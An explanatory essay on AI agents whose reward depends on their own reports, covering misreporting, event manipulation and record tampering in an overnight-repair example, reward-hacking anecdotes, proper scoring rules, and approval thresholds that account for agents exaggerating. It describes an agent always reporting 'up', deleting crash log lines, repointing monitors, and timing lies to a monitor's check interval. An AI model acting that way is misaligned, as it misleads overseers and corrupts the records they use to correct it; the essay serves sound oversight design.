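# AI agents that report on events affecting their own rewards

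## The problem: an agent that acts, reports and is paid on its report

AI agents are programs, most of them now built on large language models, that carry out tasks over many steps, such as writing and running code, managing inboxes and placing trades. When they finish, they usually report how the work went. Whoever receives the report then acts on it, for example by shipping the code, closing the ticket, or giving the agent a higher score or a harder job. The agent's reward therefore often depends on its own account of its work. Economists have studied such arrangements among people for half a century. Engineers face the same problem when software makes payments based on facts it cannot observe, as when a program on a blockchain relies on an outside service, called an oracle, for a price.

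Analyzing this problem requires distinguishing the event, the record, the report and the reward. The *event* is the fact being reported, such as whether a server kept running. The *record* is the trace of the event that someone reads when the reward is due, such as a log, a price, a video or a published result. The *report* is what an agent, the *reporter*, states about the event. The *reward* is what the *principal*, the person or system that relies on the report, gives based on the report, the record or both. An outside witness can influence only the report, but an AI agent often works in the same environment where the event happens and the record is kept, and can influence those too.

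An agent is "paid" in reward, a number used in reinforcement learning, which is a common way of training AI systems. The agent tries out actions, receives a reward after them, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about AI systems that surprised their makers, gives the example of a cleaning robot that receives positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes the process that computes the reward, which typically consists of a piece of code, called the reward function, and some mechanism that feeds it data from sensors. The paper distinguishes the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers had in mind, from the observed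 reward, which the agent actually receives and is trained on.

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) offers two readings of what it means for an AI system to have preferences. On the literal reading, its preferences are its rewards, though training shapes them in ways that nobody fully understands. On the more modest reading, "preference" is shorthand for coherent behaviour. If a system's choices are stable enough, an observer can describe them as if they maximised something. The modest reading is enough here. Saying that an agent "does best" to lie means that lying collects the most reward, so pressure towards more reward pushes the agent towards lying.

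### An overnight repair

Suppose a company gives an agent a faulty online service to repair overnight, and the agent reports the next morning whether the service stayed up. The service has a 0.8 chance of staying up if the agent works carefully and a 0.5 chance if it works carelessly. The company pays the agent 1 if it reports "up" and nothing if it reports "down". Careful work also takes time, computing power and tests, at a total cost of 0.1.

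If the agent reports what happened, careful work is worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 to it and careless work is worth 0.5. The payment therefore gives the agent a reason to work carefully, and would do so at any cost of care below 0.3. But the company's only evidence is the agent's report, and nothing ensures that the report matches the service.

| Work | Report | Agent's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | What happened | 0.7 |
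| Careless | What happened | 0.5 |
| Careful | Always "up" | 0.9 |
| Careless | Always "up" | 1.0 |

The agent does best to work carelessly and always say "up". This holds however little effort care takes, because an agent that always says "up" is paid the same whether or not it takes care. The company pays in full every morning for a service that fails on half the nights. It also learns nothing from the report, since the chance that the service stayed up is 0.5 both before and after the report comes in.

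In game theory, a strategy is a complete plan, which here covers how the agent works and what it reports in each case. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no participant can gain by changing only their own. Suppose the agent always works carelessly and reports "up", and the company ignores the report when deciding whether to send customers to the service. This is an equilibrium because the agent would lose by reporting "down" and the company would gain nothing by using the report. It is a bad equilibrium, but both would have to change their strategies to leave it profitably.

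Economists call the rules that turn reports into outcomes a mechanism. A mechanism is incentive compatible when honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium. *Popular information*, the Nobel Prize organisation's lay account of the field, credits Leonid Hurwicz with introducing incentive compatibility in 1972. Its companion text, *Mechanism design theory*, explains that under such a mechanism each participant does best "to put their cards on the table". Paying 1 for the word "up" is not incentive compatible, because on the morning after an outage an honest report earns 0 and a lie earns 1.

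Paying an agent on its own report also conflicts with Bengt Holmström's 1979 argument that pay should depend on signals that carry information about what the worker did out of sight. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, describes a paid report as the adversarial inversion of that principle, because it is the signal the agent controls most. In Della Penna's example, which resembles the overnight repair, a customer wants to migrate a production system, and competing providers submit free-form plans and forecasts. A single language model could read the submissions, choose a provider, later decide whether the work succeeded, explain the result and assign the payments. The provider's text should influence the choice of provider, but it "must not write its own answer key". When one model does all of this, the text can also sway the verdict on the provider's success. In the overnight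 repair, the agent's report is the only basis for judging whether the work succeeded.

### Misreporting, event manipulation and record tampering

So far the agent has *misreported*, meaning that its report differs from what it believes, but it has not changed the event or the record. An obvious response is to ignore the report. Suppose the company now pays 1 if the service's log shows no outage. The report no longer affects the agent's pay, careful work is again worth 0.7 to the agent against 0.5 for careless work, and the problem seems to be solved.

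The problem would end there if the agent had no other options, but it still has the administrator's rights it needed to repair the service. Shortly before midnight, it could turn away nearly all the traffic so that the faulty code never runs under load and the service stays up. The log and a report of "up" would both be accurate, but the server would have answered almost nobody. This is *event manipulation*, which means acting on the world so that the event itself comes out in the reporter's favour. If blocking traffic costs next to nothing, the agent earns close to 1 by doing it.

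The agent could also let the service crash and then delete the log lines that show the crash, or point the monitor at another machine that never crashes. This is *record tampering*, which means changing the record so that it no longer shows what happened. The agent again gets a reward of about 1.

An agent can tamper with its reward without breaking into a file. Dharna and colleagues retell a 2017 experiment in which researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects. People watched pairs of short video clips, all shown from one angle, and picked the one that looked closer to success. Those judgments supplied the reward. The robot learned to place its claw between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it, and the researchers had to add visual cues for depth. The video was unaltered, but it no longer showed whether the robot had grasped the object. Everitt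 and colleagues describe a hypothetical self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, appears to be at its destination, and stops driving. In their formal models, this counts as tampering with the input to the reward function.

Both new options beat 0.7, so the company's fix changes the agent's best plan, but the new plan still isn't a good one. If the company instead locks the log and removes the traffic controls but keeps paying the agent based on its report, the agent goes back to reporting "up". An agent can also combine methods, for example by cleaning up the log and then filing a false report that agrees with it.

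Economic theory reaches a related conclusion with a more general argument. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, distinguishes hidden information, which the agent has and the principal lacks, from hidden action, which the agent takes unobserved. Removing only one of them does not in general give the principal the result it could get with neither. The two also interact, because an agent can combine a false report with a changed action. A designer therefore has to evaluate each possible report together with the action that would benefit the agent most alongside it. Bergemann and colleagues call this combination a double deviation, and require a mechanism to deter it so that the agent both reports honestly and acts as instructed.

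In both models the agent reports on itself before acting, whereas the repair agent acts first. The same point still applies to the repair. An honest agent loses 0.2 by switching from careful to careless work, while an agent that always reports "up" gains 0.1. A company that assumed reports would be honest, and checked only whether the agent would gain by being careless, would conclude that it had bought careful work.

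Bergemann and colleagues' framework assumes that an agent can withhold evidence about its abilities but cannot fabricate any. A capable system can therefore pass for a weak one by doing badly on a test, though a weak one can't pass for a capable one. That assumption seems reasonable for tests of skill, but it fails for the overnight log, because an agent with access to the log can record a bad night as a good one. A guarantee of honesty that depends on an unforgeable record does not apply to such an agent.

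### Honest reports and true reports

A report can be wrong without being a misreport. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls an answer truthful when it matches the facts and honest when it matches the speaker's own belief. In its example, a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When they wrongly signal offside and the referee follows them, the call is honest but not truthful. Another referee has perfect linesmen but is convinced that somebody has bribed them, so this referee overrules a correct signal and is also honest but wrong. More information would have prevented the first referee's error, but the second referee already had all the information and erred because of a bad model of the world.

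*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, makes the same distinction in its measurements. It measures honesty by comparing a model's statement with its belief, and accuracy by comparing its belief with the facts. It defines a lie as a statement that contradicts the speaker's belief and is made with the intent that the listener accept it. In this report, misreporting requires only that the statement contradict the belief. This definition avoids the need to determine what a program intends, but it still requires determining what the program believes, which is difficult.

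The distinction matters for pay because a principal needs true reports, and misreporting is only one reason it might not get them. Friedl and colleagues count an answer as honest if the agent considers no other answer more probable. Suppose the repair agent never checks the service in the morning. After careful work, it thinks the service is up with probability 0.8, so it honestly reports "up" and is wrong one day in five. After careless work, the probability is 0.5, and "up" still counts as honest because "down" is no more probable. An agent could therefore work carelessly, never check, report "up" every day, be wrong half the time, and collect the full payment without misreporting. Honesty in this sense is of little use to the company unless the agent also has some reason to check.

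Friedl and colleagues also explain why a principal can't just reward honesty. Developers usually can't tell reliably what a system believes, so they can reward only answers that agree with the truth as far as somebody can check it. If the check is infallible, the agent does best to say what it believes, like a referee whose calls all go to a perfect video review. Random errors in the check may not remove that incentive, but errors that the agent can learn to predict do, because reward then goes to whatever answer the checker will accept. If the company's monitor tests the service every five minutes, an agent that has learned the timing does best to say "up" after any outage short enough to fall between two tests.

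### Two neighbouring problems

Much reward gaming, or reward hacking, involves no false report and no damaged record. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, designers rewarded an agent with the game's own score, assuming that a high score meant finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle forever and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and never finished, yet its average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players. In a 2021 competition on the dungeon game NetHack, agents stayed on the early levels to kill monsters for points instead of descending toward the game's goal. Both games recorded the score correctly, but the score was the wrong measure of what the agents were meant to achieve.

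One way to tell the problems apart is to imagine a perfect measure, one that captures exactly what the principal cares about. Gaming disappears. Lying about the perfect measure remains possible, and so does forging it. Event manipulation sits less neatly. Turning away traffic to keep a server up is a way of gaming "uptime", and a better measure, such as customers served, would put a stop to it. But an agent that has forecast an outage, and earns money for being right, gains by pulling the plug even when everyone agrees on what an outage is and why it matters. (Everitt and colleagues draw the border in a slightly different place: they treat tampering with a reward function's inputs as one variety of gaming, in which the function receives false information.)

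The other related problem is insider trading. An engineer who reads the log at five in the morning and bets on "down" before anyone else knows about the outage profits from learning of it early. The bet doesn't change the outage, which has already happened, and if anything it moves the market price towards the truth. The repair agent doesn't need to know early, because it helped determine the outcome.

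Real cases can involve both private information and control over the outcome. In February 2026 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission issued an advisory on prediction markets, exchanges where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event occurs. The advisory followed two cases on the exchange Kalshi involving misuse of nonpublic information and fraud. In one, according to Mondo Visione's *CFTC Enforcement Division Issues Prediction Markets Advisory* (2026), videos posted in May 2025 appeared to show a political candidate trading on his own candidacy. A candidate knows things about the campaign that other traders don't, and can also end it by withdrawing. Publishing everything the candidate knows would remove the information advantage, but the candidate could still withdraw.

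## Scoring rules, and why a stake in the decision breaks them

In the overnight repair example, the company paid the agent for reporting that the service was up, and the agent reported this every morning. Suppose the company instead asks for the probability that the service stayed up, and pays after an engineer has checked. A scoring rule is a formula that sets the payment, in money or reward, based on the reported probability and the outcome. Let p be the probability the reporter believes and r the probability it reports. The rule is *proper* if, whatever p is, reporting r = p gives the reporter the highest expected payment. It is *strictly proper* if every other report gives a lower expected payment.

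Some sensible-looking formulas fail this test. Suppose the company pays r if the service stayed up and 1 − r if it didn't. An agent that believes the probability it stayed up is 0.8 expects 0.8r + 0.2(1 − r) = 0.2 + 0.6r. This grows with r, so the agent reports 1. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, find a similar fault in a linear score for forecasts of continuous quantities, which rewards forecasters for overstating the probability of whatever they think most likely.

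The Brier rule, which the meteorological statistician Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, passes this test. Let x be 1 if the service stayed up and 0 if it went down. The company pays a fixed fee minus (x − r)². An agent with belief p expects to lose p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r², which rearranges to (r − p)² + p(1 − p). The agent's choice of r has no effect on p(1 − p), and (r − p)² is smallest at r = p. An agent with a belief of 0.8 loses 0.16 on average if it reports 0.8, and 0.20 if it reports 1.

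The logarithmic rule, which dates back at least to I. J. Good in 1952, gives a score of ln r if the event happens and ln(1 − r) if it doesn't. It penalizes false certainty much more heavily, since a forecast of 1 that fails scores negative infinity. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that this score is the negative of the cross-entropy loss that developers use to train large language models.

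Unlike a reward for simply reporting "up", either rule also gives the repair agent a reason to check the service before reporting. An agent that believes the service is up with probability 0.8 and doesn't check expects a Brier deduction of 0.16. If it checks, it knows the answer and avoids the deduction, so it gains by checking whenever the check itself reduces its reward by less than 0.16.

### Where proper rules come from

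John McCarthy in 1956 and Leonard Savage in 1971 found that all proper rules have one form, and Gneiting and Raftery gave a rigorous version of the result. Take any convex function G on the interval from 0 to 1, meaning a curve that bends upwards like a bowl, and let G′ be its slope. Pay G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r) if the event happens and G(r) − rG′(r) if it doesn't. A reporter with belief p then expects

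S(r; p) = G(r) + G′(r)(p − r).

Every rule of this form is proper, and strictly proper if the graph of G has no straight segments. Apart from technical conditions on infinite payments, there are no other proper rules. The Brier rule comes from G(r) = r², up to an amount that depends only on the outcome, and the logarithmic rule comes from G(r) = r ln r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r).

The graph of G shows why honesty is optimal. As a function of p, S(r; p) is the tangent to G at r. The reporter chooses a tangent by choosing its report, and its expected payment is the height of that tangent at its true belief p. Because G is bowl-shaped, its tangents never rise above it, so the highest tangent at p is the one that touches G there. The reporter gets that tangent by reporting p. For the Brier rule and a belief of 0.8, the curve has height 0.64, while the tangent at r = 1 has height 0.60. Claiming certainty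 therefore lowers the expected payment by 0.04, which equals (1 − 0.8)².

To prove the converse, take any proper rule and fix a report. The expected payment is then a straight line in p, because it averages two fixed amounts with weights p and 1 − p. Each report gives one such line, and at every p honest reporting earns the value of the highest one. G is the upper edge of these lines, so it is convex, as the upper edge of any collection of straight lines must be.

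The argument depends on the reporter caring about its average payment. Savage doubted that people would do this when the sums were large. Sono (2006) reproduces the passage in *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*, a Japanese commentary on the last part of Savage's paper. Larger swings in pay make experts think harder, but they also give risk-averse experts a reason to report numbers they don't believe. Savage hoped that small or even symbolic payments would be enough.

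### Four premises

The tangent-line proof also depends on four premises about the reporter's situation:

- The report does not move the event, so p stays where it is while the reporter chooses r.
- The reporter does not act on the event, so it cannot choose p either.
- Someone else keeps the record, so the payment depends on what really happened.
- The reporter gains nothing from its report except payment for accuracy.

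A published forecast of a bank run can help cause one, and the repair agent can use its administrator rights to crash the server or rewrite the log. But a reporter can be dishonest even when it can't change the event or the record. People usually ask for a forecast to help them make a decision, and the forecaster often cares what they decide.

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) illustrates this with the mayor of a small town, who must hold a ceremony either in the park or in a rented banquet hall. The mayor asks the local weather forecaster for the probability of rain and will rent the hall if the answer is high enough. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the mayor rents it.

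Suppose the mayor rents the hall when the forecast is 0.5 or higher, pays the forecaster by the Brier rule, and the kickback is worth 0.04 on the same scale. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.35 loses 0.15² = 0.0225 in expected payment by reporting 0.5, but collects the 0.04 kickback. The forecaster gains by lying whenever the believed probability is between 0.3 and 0.5. In each of those cases, the mayor rents a hall she would not have rented if the forecast had been honest.

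### Why small lies pay

The size of the distortion is easiest to calculate when the reporter's stake rises steadily with its report, as it might if a company sent more work to agents that sound more confident. Let b be the weight on accuracy and g the value of each unit of reported confidence. Leaving out terms it can't affect, the agent maximises

−b(r − p)² + g·r.

Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives −2b(r − p) + g = 0, so r = p + g/(2b). With b = 1 and g = 0.1, the agent reports 0.05 more than it believes. It loses 0.0025 in score and gains 0.005 from the stake. If the company weights accuracy ten times as heavily, the exaggeration falls to 0.005, but no finite weight brings it to zero.

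The same thing happens with other strictly proper rules. An honest report maximizes the expected score, and the expected-score curve is flat at its maximum. A lie of size e therefore lowers the expected score in proportion to e², while a stake that slopes at that point adds a gain proportional to e. If e shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01, the loss falls a hundredfold and the gain only tenfold, so a small enough lie always increases the agent's total expected reward. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) gives the general formula for smooth scores and small stakes. The exaggeration is roughly the slope of the stake divided by the curvature of the score, which is b times the second derivative of G. For the Brier rule that second derivative is 2, which gives g/(2b) again. A principal can make lies smaller by choosing a more sharply curved score, but can't eliminate them.

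A penalty proportional to |r − p| would do better, because it has a sharp corner at r = p, so a weak enough stake could not move the report away from p. But no payment based on outcomes produces such a penalty on average. The principal would have to compare the report with the agent's belief, and it wouldn't need the report if it could observe that belief.

A stake that rises at a constant rate with the report does little harm if the principal knows its size. Under the Brier rule, every agent adds the same g/(2b) to its report, and the principal can subtract it, except when an agent is so confident that the exaggerated report would pass 1. Most decisions, however, are all or nothing. The mayor either rents the hall or doesn't, so the forecaster's stake jumps at the threshold. A forecaster whose honest estimate is just below the threshold can gain the whole kickback by exaggerating slightly,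 with almost no loss in expected score.

### Cancelling the stake

Boutilier proposes paying the expert a proper score minus whatever the expert gains from the decision. The mayor would deduct 0.04 from the forecaster's pay each time she rents the hall. The deduction cancels the kickback, leaving only the score, so honesty is optimal again. Boutilier proves that every payment scheme that keeps such an expert honest has this form. The mayor doesn't need to reveal her threshold in advance, as long as she promises to deduct the forecaster's gain from whichever venue she picks.

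The forecaster might prefer not to take part in this arrangement, though. If the mayor would probably rent the hall without any forecast, a forecaster who stays silent keeps the kickback without any deduction. To guarantee a forecast, the mayor must pay enough that honest reporting never leaves the forecaster worse off than if she had chosen the forecaster's favorite venue. In the worst case, this costs her the full difference between the forecaster's best and worst results. Boutilier therefore advises principals to consult experts whose interests match theirs or whose stakes are small compared with the principal's own. The alternative is to use an expert who can't refuse, such as an employee.

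The mayor also has to know how large the kickback is. If she knows each of the expert's possible gains only to within a range of width δ, the expert can gain up to 2δ by lying. Under the Brier rule with b = 1, the report can then be off by as much as the square root of 2δ. A range of 0.005 allows an error of 0.1, again because a small lie lowers the expert's expected score very little. The decision suffers less, because the expert is most tempted to lie near the threshold, where the mayor hardly cares which venue she gets.

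### Raising the bar

Lovén and Tarkoma study a case in which the principal can't subtract anything, because the AI agent has no budget from which to collect a charge. The agent wants permission to carry out an action without human review. It knows the probability p that the action will succeed, and it reports it as r, which may differ from p. Its training has already fixed a strictly proper score with weight b, and permission is worth g to it. The principal can choose only the approval rule, which gives the probability of approval for each report.

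The overseer's own payoffs determine which agents to approve. If the payoff is 3 for a success, −2 for a failure and 0 for a refusal, approval breaks even when the probability of success, p, is 0.4, since 0.4 × 3 = 0.6 × 2. The overseer would like to approve every agent with p above 0.4 and refuse every agent with p below it.

No rule can always decide correctly and keep the agents honest. If every agent reported honestly, correct decisions would require refusal just below 0.4 and approval just above it. But then an agent at 0.39 would gain g by reporting 0.41 and lose only 0.0004b. The formal theorem is that the overseer's best rule is never a straight line. An agent can always report its own p without penalty, so a rule that offers any chance of approval at reports below 0.4 approves some agents that should be refused. The chance of approval must therefore be zero for reports up to 0.4,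 and a straight line that is zero over an interval is zero everywhere, so it approves nobody. Within this set-up, agents stay honest only under rules that ignore their reports.

The overseer can still make correct decisions by predicting the lies. In Lovén and Tarkoma's running example, the score is the Brier rule and g/b = 0.09. An agent will exaggerate to win approval as long as the penalty, b(r − p)², is less than the gain from approval, g, which means it will exaggerate by up to 0.3. If the overseer sets the approval threshold at the break-even point of 0.4, it approves every agent with p above 0.1. If it sets the threshold at 0.7, an agent with p = 0.4 faces a penalty for lying that exactly equals the gain from approval. Agents with p below 0.4 would lose by lying, so they report honestly and the overseer refuses them. Agents with p between 0.4 and 0.7 report 0.7 and get approval, and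 agents with p above 0.7 have no reason to lie.

| Agent's chance of success | Right decision | With the bar at 0.4 | With the bar at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Refuse | Reports 0.05, refused | Reports 0.05, refused |
| 0.2 | Refuse | Reports 0.4, approved | Reports 0.2, refused |
| 0.5 | Approve | Reports 0.5, approved | Reports 0.7, approved |
| 0.8 | Approve | Reports 0.8, approved | Reports 0.8, approved |

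With the higher bar, the overseer makes the same decisions as if it could see every p. The bar depends on the break-even point, g/b and the scoring rule, but not on how many good and bad agents there are. With G(p) = p² + ½p³ in place of the Brier rule's p², the right bar for the same example is about 0.62, and an overseer who used 0.7 would refuse some agents that deserved approval.

The overseer can also replace the sudden cut-off with a gradual rise, approving reports between 0.4 and 0.7 with probability (r − 0.4)²/0.09, without changing the decisions. For this to work in the example, the approval probability must somewhere rise at a rate of at least 20/3, or about 0.067 for each 0.01 of reported confidence. A slightly gentler rule leads to only slightly worse decisions, because the loss grows with the cube of the shortfall in steepness.

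The overseer loses information. A report of 0.7 can come from an agent with any belief between 0.4 and 0.7, and no correction can recover that belief. This doesn't matter if the overseer uses the report only to approve or reject. It matters if a clinician reads the number as a risk, someone averages it with other forecasts, or an insurer uses it to set a premium. Lovén and Tarkoma also work out that if the overseer could charge the agent exactly g for approval, which is Boutilier's deduction, reports would become honest but decisions would be no better than with the raised bar.

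### What the overseer has to know

The result assumes that the overseer commits to the rule first, and that the agent knows its own p and chooses the best report for itself. It also assumes that they interact only once, over a single probability and an outcome that is either success or failure. The most demanding assumption is that the overseer knows g/b, which depends on the agent's training. Suppose the overseer requires a report of at least 0.7, but the true ratio is 0.16. Agents will then exaggerate by up to 0.4, and every agent with p above 0.3 will be approved. If the true ratio is 0.04, agents with p between 0.4 and 0.5 will report honestly and the overseer will wrongly refuse them.

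Checking reports against outcomes reveals such mistakes slowly, because the number of cases needed to detect an exaggeration grows with the inverse square of its size. An exaggeration a tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many cases to detect. Where a learned reward model scores both accuracy and permission, developers may find it easier to lower g/b in training, which moves the right bar closer to 0.4 and makes the lies smaller.

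If the stake is too large, even the highest bar won't keep out every agent below break-even. In the example, an agent at 0.4 that lies has an expected penalty of at most 0.6² × b = 0.36b, which it incurs by claiming certainty. Once g is above 0.36b, some agents below 0.4 will claim certainty too. The overseer can respond by approving only some of the reports of 1, chosen at random. If g/b is 0.72, it approves them with probability one half and refuses all other reports. The expected gain from claiming certainty is then only 0.36b, so agents above 0.4 still claim it and those below don't. But the overseer turns away half of the agents it should approve, and gets half of the benefit. Lovén and Tarkoma show that this is the best rule that keeps out nearly all agents below break-even. They leave open whether letting in a few of those agents would do better. The logarithmic rule avoids the problem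 because an agent that claims certainty without being certain has an infinite expected penalty.

Their formula also penalizes every agent for inaccuracy, including those whose actions the overseer refuses. That is reasonable if a human then carries out the refused action. If nobody does, there is no outcome to score the agent against.

### Decisions that hide the outcome

Savage described this difficulty in 1971 with the example of an oil company that asks a geologist about a possible well. If the geologist advises against it, the company doesn't drill, and the forecast "may never be tested precisely because of his advice" (quoted in Sono). Savage thought the problem was everywhere, including in operations that surgeons never attempted and students that colleges never admitted. It also arises in Della Penna's example of a customer who picks one provider for a migration and never learns how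 the rejected plans would have turned out.

A decision market, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999, has this problem. The decision maker opens one forecast market for each possible action, takes the action with the best forecast, and cancels the other markets. In each market, experts take turns replacing the current forecast, and each expert receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the one it replaced. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues give the example of a manager who will hire one of two developers. The markets give developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert believes A's chance is 70% and agrees that B's is 80%.

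If the expert is honest, the manager hires B, so the expert's improvement to A's forecast goes unscored and the expert earns nothing. If the expert instead pushes B's forecast down to 65%, the manager hires A, and under the Brier rule the expert earns 0.1² = 0.01 on average for correcting A's forecast. The expert loses nothing by lying about B, because the manager cancels that market. The expert has taken no bribe and has no friends among the developers, so the stake in the decision comes entirely from the payment for accuracy.

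Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule makes honest forecasting optimal for every expert in a market when the decision maker always takes the action that looks best. With a single expert, a suitable rule can at least get that expert to name the best action truthfully.

Chen and colleagues repair the market by making the decision partly random. Each action must have some chance of being taken, and the decision maker divides the score for the chosen action by the probability of choosing it. Suppose the manager hires the market's favourite with probability 0.9 and the other developer with probability 0.1. If B is the favourite, the expert has a 0.1 chance of receiving ten times the score for A, so correcting the forecast for A adds 0.01 to the expert's score on average. If the expert lies and makes A the favourite, the chance is 0.9 and the multiplier is 1/0.9,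 so the correction again adds 0.01 on average. The false forecast for B now lowers the expert's score by 0.15² = 0.0225 on average, so the expert no longer gains by lying.

They also prove that the randomness is unavoidable. If two experts disagree only about an action that the decision maker will certainly not take, no outcome can favor one expert's belief over the other's, so no payment can give each of them a strict reason to report their own belief.

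The repair requires the manager to hire the less promising developer one time in ten. Cutting that to one time in a hundred means multiplying the scores for that developer by a hundred, and the manager's worst possible loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The manager's budget therefore sets a minimum on how often they must hire the less promising developer. The manager's commitment to do so is also hard to believe, because once the forecasts are in, the manager would rather hire the favourite. Chen and colleagues concede that promising otherwise is "simply not credible behavior". Their proof covers only experts with no outside interest in the decision, so a friend of developer A might still lie. It also covers one forecast at a time, and an expert who trades repeatedly may gain by misleading the others first.

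Savage suggested another way to avoid the problem, giving the expert a share in the business. An expert who owns 5% of the project does best when the manager hires the better developer. This fits Boutilier's finding that an expert who wants the same decisions as the principal needs no compensation. But the share rewards the choice of developer, not the accuracy of the forecasts behind it. An expert whose true forecasts for two developers are 70% and 80% could report 10% and 90% and earn the same amount.

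## Forecasters who can change the event

Proper scoring rules assume, among other things, that neither the report nor the reporter's actions affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that John McCarthy made this explicit in 1956 by assuming that neither the forecaster nor the person paying could influence the event.

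Proper rules are vulnerable when either premise fails, because every report under them is also a bet on the event. In the general formula, the payment if the event happens exceeds the payment if it doesn't by G′(r), the slope of the curve at the report. For the Brier rule, this difference is 2r − 1. A forecaster who reports 0.6 loses 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, so it is 0.2 better off if it happens. One who reports 0.3 is 0.4 better off if the event doesn't happen. The bet is harmless as long as the forecaster can't affect the result.

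### When the forecast moves the event

Let f(r) be the probability of the event once the forecaster has reported r. A *fixed point* is a report for which f(r) = r, so the forecast is still accurate after it has affected the event. Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as their standard of honesty, because a forecaster that reports anything else does not believe its own forecast once it has made it.

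In their example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run is

f(r) = r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9),

which has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The newspaper would be right to print 0.1 and equally right to print 0.9, but the bank probably survives the first forecast and probably fails after the second.

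Accuracy can't determine which fixed point to print, because the expected Brier loss at a fixed point p is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at both 0.1 and 0.9. If the AI instead reports 1, the alarm raises the probability of a run to 0.946 and the expected loss falls to 0.054, the lowest that any report achieves. A newspaper that rewards its AI for accuracy under the Brier rule therefore rewards it most for announcing that a bank run is certain, even though the AI knows that the figure is too high and the announcement makes a run far more likely.

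Several fixed points aren't needed for this. Take an event with the single fixed point 0.6, and let the forecast pull the probability towards itself with strength a:

f(r) = 0.6 + a(r − 0.6).

The expected Brier loss is (r − f)² + f(1 − f). The first term measures inaccuracy and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. A forecaster whose report can't affect the event can reduce only the first term, but here it can also reduce the second by pushing the event's probability away from one half. If d = r − 0.6, the loss is 0.24 − 0.2ad + (1 − 2a)d². When a = 0.25, the loss is lowest at d = 0.05, which means a report of r = 0.65.

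| Strength a | Best report | True probability | Expected loss | Loss at the honest report of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.6125 | 0.23875 | 0.24 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.232 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.24 |

The error grows much faster than the influence. At a = 0.25 the report is 0.0375 too high, and at a = 0.5 it is 0.2 too high.

### How large the error gets

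For a smooth rule and a smooth f, the best report between 0 and 1 satisfies

r − f(r) = f′(r) · G′(r)/G″(r).

The numerator is the forecaster's bet on the event multiplied by its influence over the event. The denominator is the curvature of the score, which also limited exaggeration when the forecaster had a stake in a decision. Here, the scoring rule itself creates the stake.

The best report is a fixed point only if the right-hand side is zero. This requires either that the forecast has no influence at that exact point or that the bet is zero there, which under the Brier rule means a report of 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for smooth f drawn at random, under mild conditions, this happens with probability zero. They also prove that for every strictly proper rule and any point strictly between 0 and 1, there is a world where that point is the only fixed point but another report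 scores higher.

Under the Brier rule with two outcomes, the error is at most half the steepest slope of f. The logarithmic rule lowers this bound to about 0.22 times that slope. A principal can make the error as small as it likes by choosing a curve with G′(r) = e^(Kr) and a large enough K, because the error is then at most the steepest slope divided by K.

This rule rewards accuracy very unevenly. If the slope can reach 0.5 and the principal wants errors below 0.01, K must be 50. A small misreport near 2/3 then lowers the forecaster's reward about 4,000 times as much as an equal one near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to offering a human expert millions of dollars in one range and a few cents in another, and expect an AI trained this way to forecast badly where the stakes are tiny. They prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this defect, and that the unevenness grows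 exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. The rule also still favours some fixed points over others. In the bank example, a large K makes the AI report close to 0.9, while the mirror-image curve makes it report close to 0.1.

With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the worst-case error arbitrarily small. When the forecaster's influence is small, the remaining error shrinks only in proportion to that influence.

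To estimate the size of typical errors, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts over five outcomes under the Brier rule. They drew 1,000 random worlds in which the true probabilities depended linearly on the forecast, and 948 runs finished in time. On average, the best report was 0.100 away from the true probabilities and 0.152 away from the fixed point, measured as straight-line distance. Moving about 7 percentage points from one outcome to another produces a distance of 0.1. Half of the runs had errors below 0.076, and a quarter had errors above 0.138. The averages show that large errors can occur without a contrived example, but they don't predict the error of any real forecaster, because the simulated worlds are simplified and the forecast often has a lot of influence in them.

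### Training that ignores the forecast's effect

The forecaster misreports because it chooses the report and the event together. Developers can instead collect the outcomes that followed its last forecasts, treat them as fixed data, and train the forecaster to fit them. Each new forecast then equals the probability that the previous one produced. In the linear example with a = 0.5, a forecaster that starts at 1 moves to 0.8, then 0.7, then 0.65, and settles at the fixed point, 0.6. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several training methods of this kind lead to fixed points under suitable conditions. Prediction markets also do so when each trader is too small to move the price much.

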